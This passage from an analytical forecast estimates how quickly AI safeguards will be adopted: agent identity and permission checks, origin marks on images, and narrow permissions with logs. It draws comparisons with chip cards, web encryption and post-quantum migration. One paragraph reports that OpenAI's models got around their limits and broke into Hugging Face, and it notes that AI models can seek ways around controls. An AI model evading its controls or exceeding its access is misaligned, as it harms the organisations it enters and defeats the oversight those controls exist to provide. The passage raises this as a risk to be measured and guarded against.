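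- FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, gives similar dates. American Banker's *FS-ISAC* reports them as 2030 or 2031 for critical uses and 2035 for the final phase.
- Singapore's regulator wants financial firms to be ready before the end of the decade, according to Ivezic (2026), in *MAS Targets Quantum Resilience for FIs by End of Decade*.
- Switzerland's regulator expects every institution to have a roadmap by mid-2027. Deloitte's *Post-Quantum Readiness for Swiss Financial Institutions* puts the share that has one at 8 percent, though Deloitte sells advice on the subject.
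- The Bank of England told lenders on 2 December to move as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026). But British regulators left their existing deadlines unchanged, as Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) reported the same day.

These dates may move earlier. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, followed 24 jurisdictions and found that regulators keep setting earlier deadlines. Meghji (2026), in *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?*, argues that the hardest deadline for American banks comes from foreign supervisors and SWIFT, the network that carries banks' international payment messages. Like Visa in 2011, SWIFT could set terms for banks supervised by different governments.

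The AI companies plan to finish three to five years before banks expect to finish even their critical systems. A bank has to keep the old methods running for every partner that still needs them. FS-ISAC's *The Timeline for Post Quantum Cryptographic Migration* (2025) lists slow peers, technology vendors and multi-year investment cycles among the obstacles. Banks wrote that paper themselves, and it reports that firms had not turned the many recommendations into action plans.

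The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly which weaknesses they found, and most banks don't. The companies have also only announced a plan, which allows about seven months. The correction from 2015 would stretch that to 10 to 21 months, so they would finish between autumn 2027 and autumn 2028. If they finish by then, AI companies' own systems belong in a faster class than banking. If they are still using the old methods in 2029, the ranges below are too short.

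The FS-ISAC paper also describes Mosca's theorem, a test of whether a migration is too slow. Some data will be exposed if the years it must stay secret plus the years the upgrade will take exceed the years until someone can break the old method. For example, if a bank's loan records must stay secret for 10 years and its upgrade takes 8, some records will be exposed if a machine that can break the encryption arrives within 18 years, because thieves can store encrypted records now and read them later. Banks' timetables assumed a quantum computer in the 2030s, but the December findings came from AI models, so the old methods may fail sooner.

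### What could make AI faster than banking

Much AI safety infrastructure is software, while chip cards needed new terminals. In the table, the software cases that had a deadline reached half of use in about two years or less. But British shops and banks replaced their hardware in about four years, roughly as long as web encryption took to reach nine tenths of use. DNSSEC is software, and nearly everyone ignored it for 17 years. Software seems to be adopted faster once somebody sets a deadline, but being software seems to do little to shorten the wait for one.

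Having few suppliers helps with both. One company's decision set the date for web encryption, and a handful of companies make most of the AI agents and image generators that people use. The advantage is smaller for security controls, because thousands of firms each decide what their assistants may open.

Suppliers can also upgrade all their users at once, as the switch to post-quantum cryptography has shown. By 2025, Chrome, Edge, a widely used encryption library and the internet company Cloudflare had begun to support the new way of agreeing keys, and FS-ISAC reported that this protected a sizeable portion of internet traffic. Most people browsing the web did nothing to get this protection. Banks, meanwhile, were still listing where they used the old methods.

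AI providers could push narrow permissions the same way, though not into software that customers have built around the old behaviour.

### What could make AI slower

Banks and card networks could measure their fraud losses. Nobody publishes a similar figure for AI, such as losses per million agent actions, so an insurer can't work out what premium to charge a careless firm and a regulator can't tell whether a rule worked. Card payments by agents are the exception, since the networks will count those disputes. For other agent actions, the lack of figures probably adds a year or more to the wait for a date to be set.

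Marks of origin and many security controls also lack a network of contracts that could shift liability, so legislation is the remaining option. Europe took more than five years to go from its payments directive to enforcement. For marks of origin, part of that wait is already over, because Europe, California and China have rules for them.

Standards for AI may become obsolete before they spread. The chip-card specifications date from the 1990s and still work, so slow adopters lost money but didn't buy something obsolete. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that an AI model had helped find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers and not yet used in any working system. Around the start of December, Anthropic published a result on the mathematics behind two of the new US standards and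 said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run, according to Otto. The method poses no practical threat so far.

Suppose use of a watermark grows by 15 percentage points a year and would reach 90 percent after six years. If new models can erase it after four, it stops at 60 percent and its replacement starts from zero. The second attempt should go faster if companies built their systems to swap one method for another. The NSA now asks for this ability in what agencies buy, and Otto's report treats it as a better sign of readiness than faith in any single algorithm. A forecast of only when a particular standard will reach 90 percent could miss this ability to switch.

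Some harms are also too large for the firm that causes them to pay. Imagine a company worth $500 million whose AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year. It would turn down a control that removed the danger for $6 million a year. A shop that lost $270 a year to counterfeit cards did not have this problem. For harms this large, a liability rule needs the support of compulsory insurance or a law that requires the control.

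The comparison also fails because AI models can look for ways around a control, while a magnetic stripe can't. OpenAI's models got around their limits in July, when they broke into Hugging Face, and the company later admitted that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A firm can therefore install a control, count as an adopter, and still be unprotected. This makes the adoption figure a weaker measure of protection, much as the policy "none" did for email, but it doesn't lengthen the time to adoption.

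In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the signatories sell defences, but if they are even roughly right, a control that spreads twice as fast as chip cards will still arrive years late.

### A range for each kind

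The ranges below count from December 2026. For agents, a card network may announce a date immediately or take about two years. The upgrade should reach half of use one to two years after the announcement, because it is mostly software and has few suppliers. Including the wait for the announcement, that makes one to four years. In the cases that reached nine tenths of use, it took from under one year to 11 years after the announcement. Without the effects of Korea's legal requirement and America's terminals, the range is about four to eight years, or four to ten including the wait for a date.

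| What has to spread | Years to half | Years to nine tenths | What would shorten it | What would lengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity and permission, among purchases by AI agents | 1 to 4 | 4 to 10 | A card network's liability rule by 2028 | Most agents browsing shops as people do |
| A readable mark of origin, among new pictures on the web | 4 to 8 | 9 to 15, perhaps never | Phones that sign photographs by default | Platforms that go on discarding records |
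| Narrow permissions, approvals and logs, among firms whose AI can move money or open clients' files | 2 to 6 | 7 to 15 | Providers switching them on for every customer | Firms loosening them, or new models defeating them |

For marks of origin, the range of years to reach half adoption is based on the growth rates in the earlier forecast, because no past case started from so small a share. The long tail allows for old photographs and for generators that people run on their own computers. For security controls, the range assumes that a regulator, court or large provider takes one to four years to impose a deadline or something similar. Most of the time between half and nine-tenths adoption is due to small firms that run downloaded models.

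The post-quantum switch could affect the first two rows. Agents and cameras authenticate themselves with digital signatures, and those that use older signing methods will need to change them. An agent's maker can replace its keys in software, but a camera whose signing method is built into a chip may have to be thrown away.

Each range should contain the true figure perhaps two times in three.

### Eight cases, chosen by hand

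If the six cases with a date were a random sample, the true median wait would lie between the shortest and longest waits about 97 percent of the time. It would fall outside that range only if all six waits were on the same side of the median (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03). But the range runs from zero to 21 years, so even a random sample of this size would give only a very rough estimate of the median.

The sample is also biased, since people rarely write histories of upgrades that went smoothly. It omits the repair of old software before the year 2000, for example. American Banker's *Citi* describes that work, in the words of a report by the bank, as "relatively contained" and as having a clear deadline. Adding this case would shorten the typical wait. It may not resemble AI much, though, because nobody could postpone the deadline, and there is no known date by which an insecure agent will do serious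 harm.

Leaving out failures biases the result the other way, toward shorter waits. The seven-year median covers only cases with an end date. Counting DNSSEC and the Korean programs as ongoing waits raises it to ten or eleven years, and including forgotten protocols that nobody installed would raise it further.

The cases are not fully independent, because Google set the date for web encryption and, with Yahoo, for bulk email. The speed of those two may reflect one company's habits and market share. Without them, the median time from announcement to adoption in half of use rises from a little over two years to between two and a half and four and a half years. Forgotten protocols probably include more failures than successes, so the ranges are more likely to be too low at the upper end than too high at the lower end.
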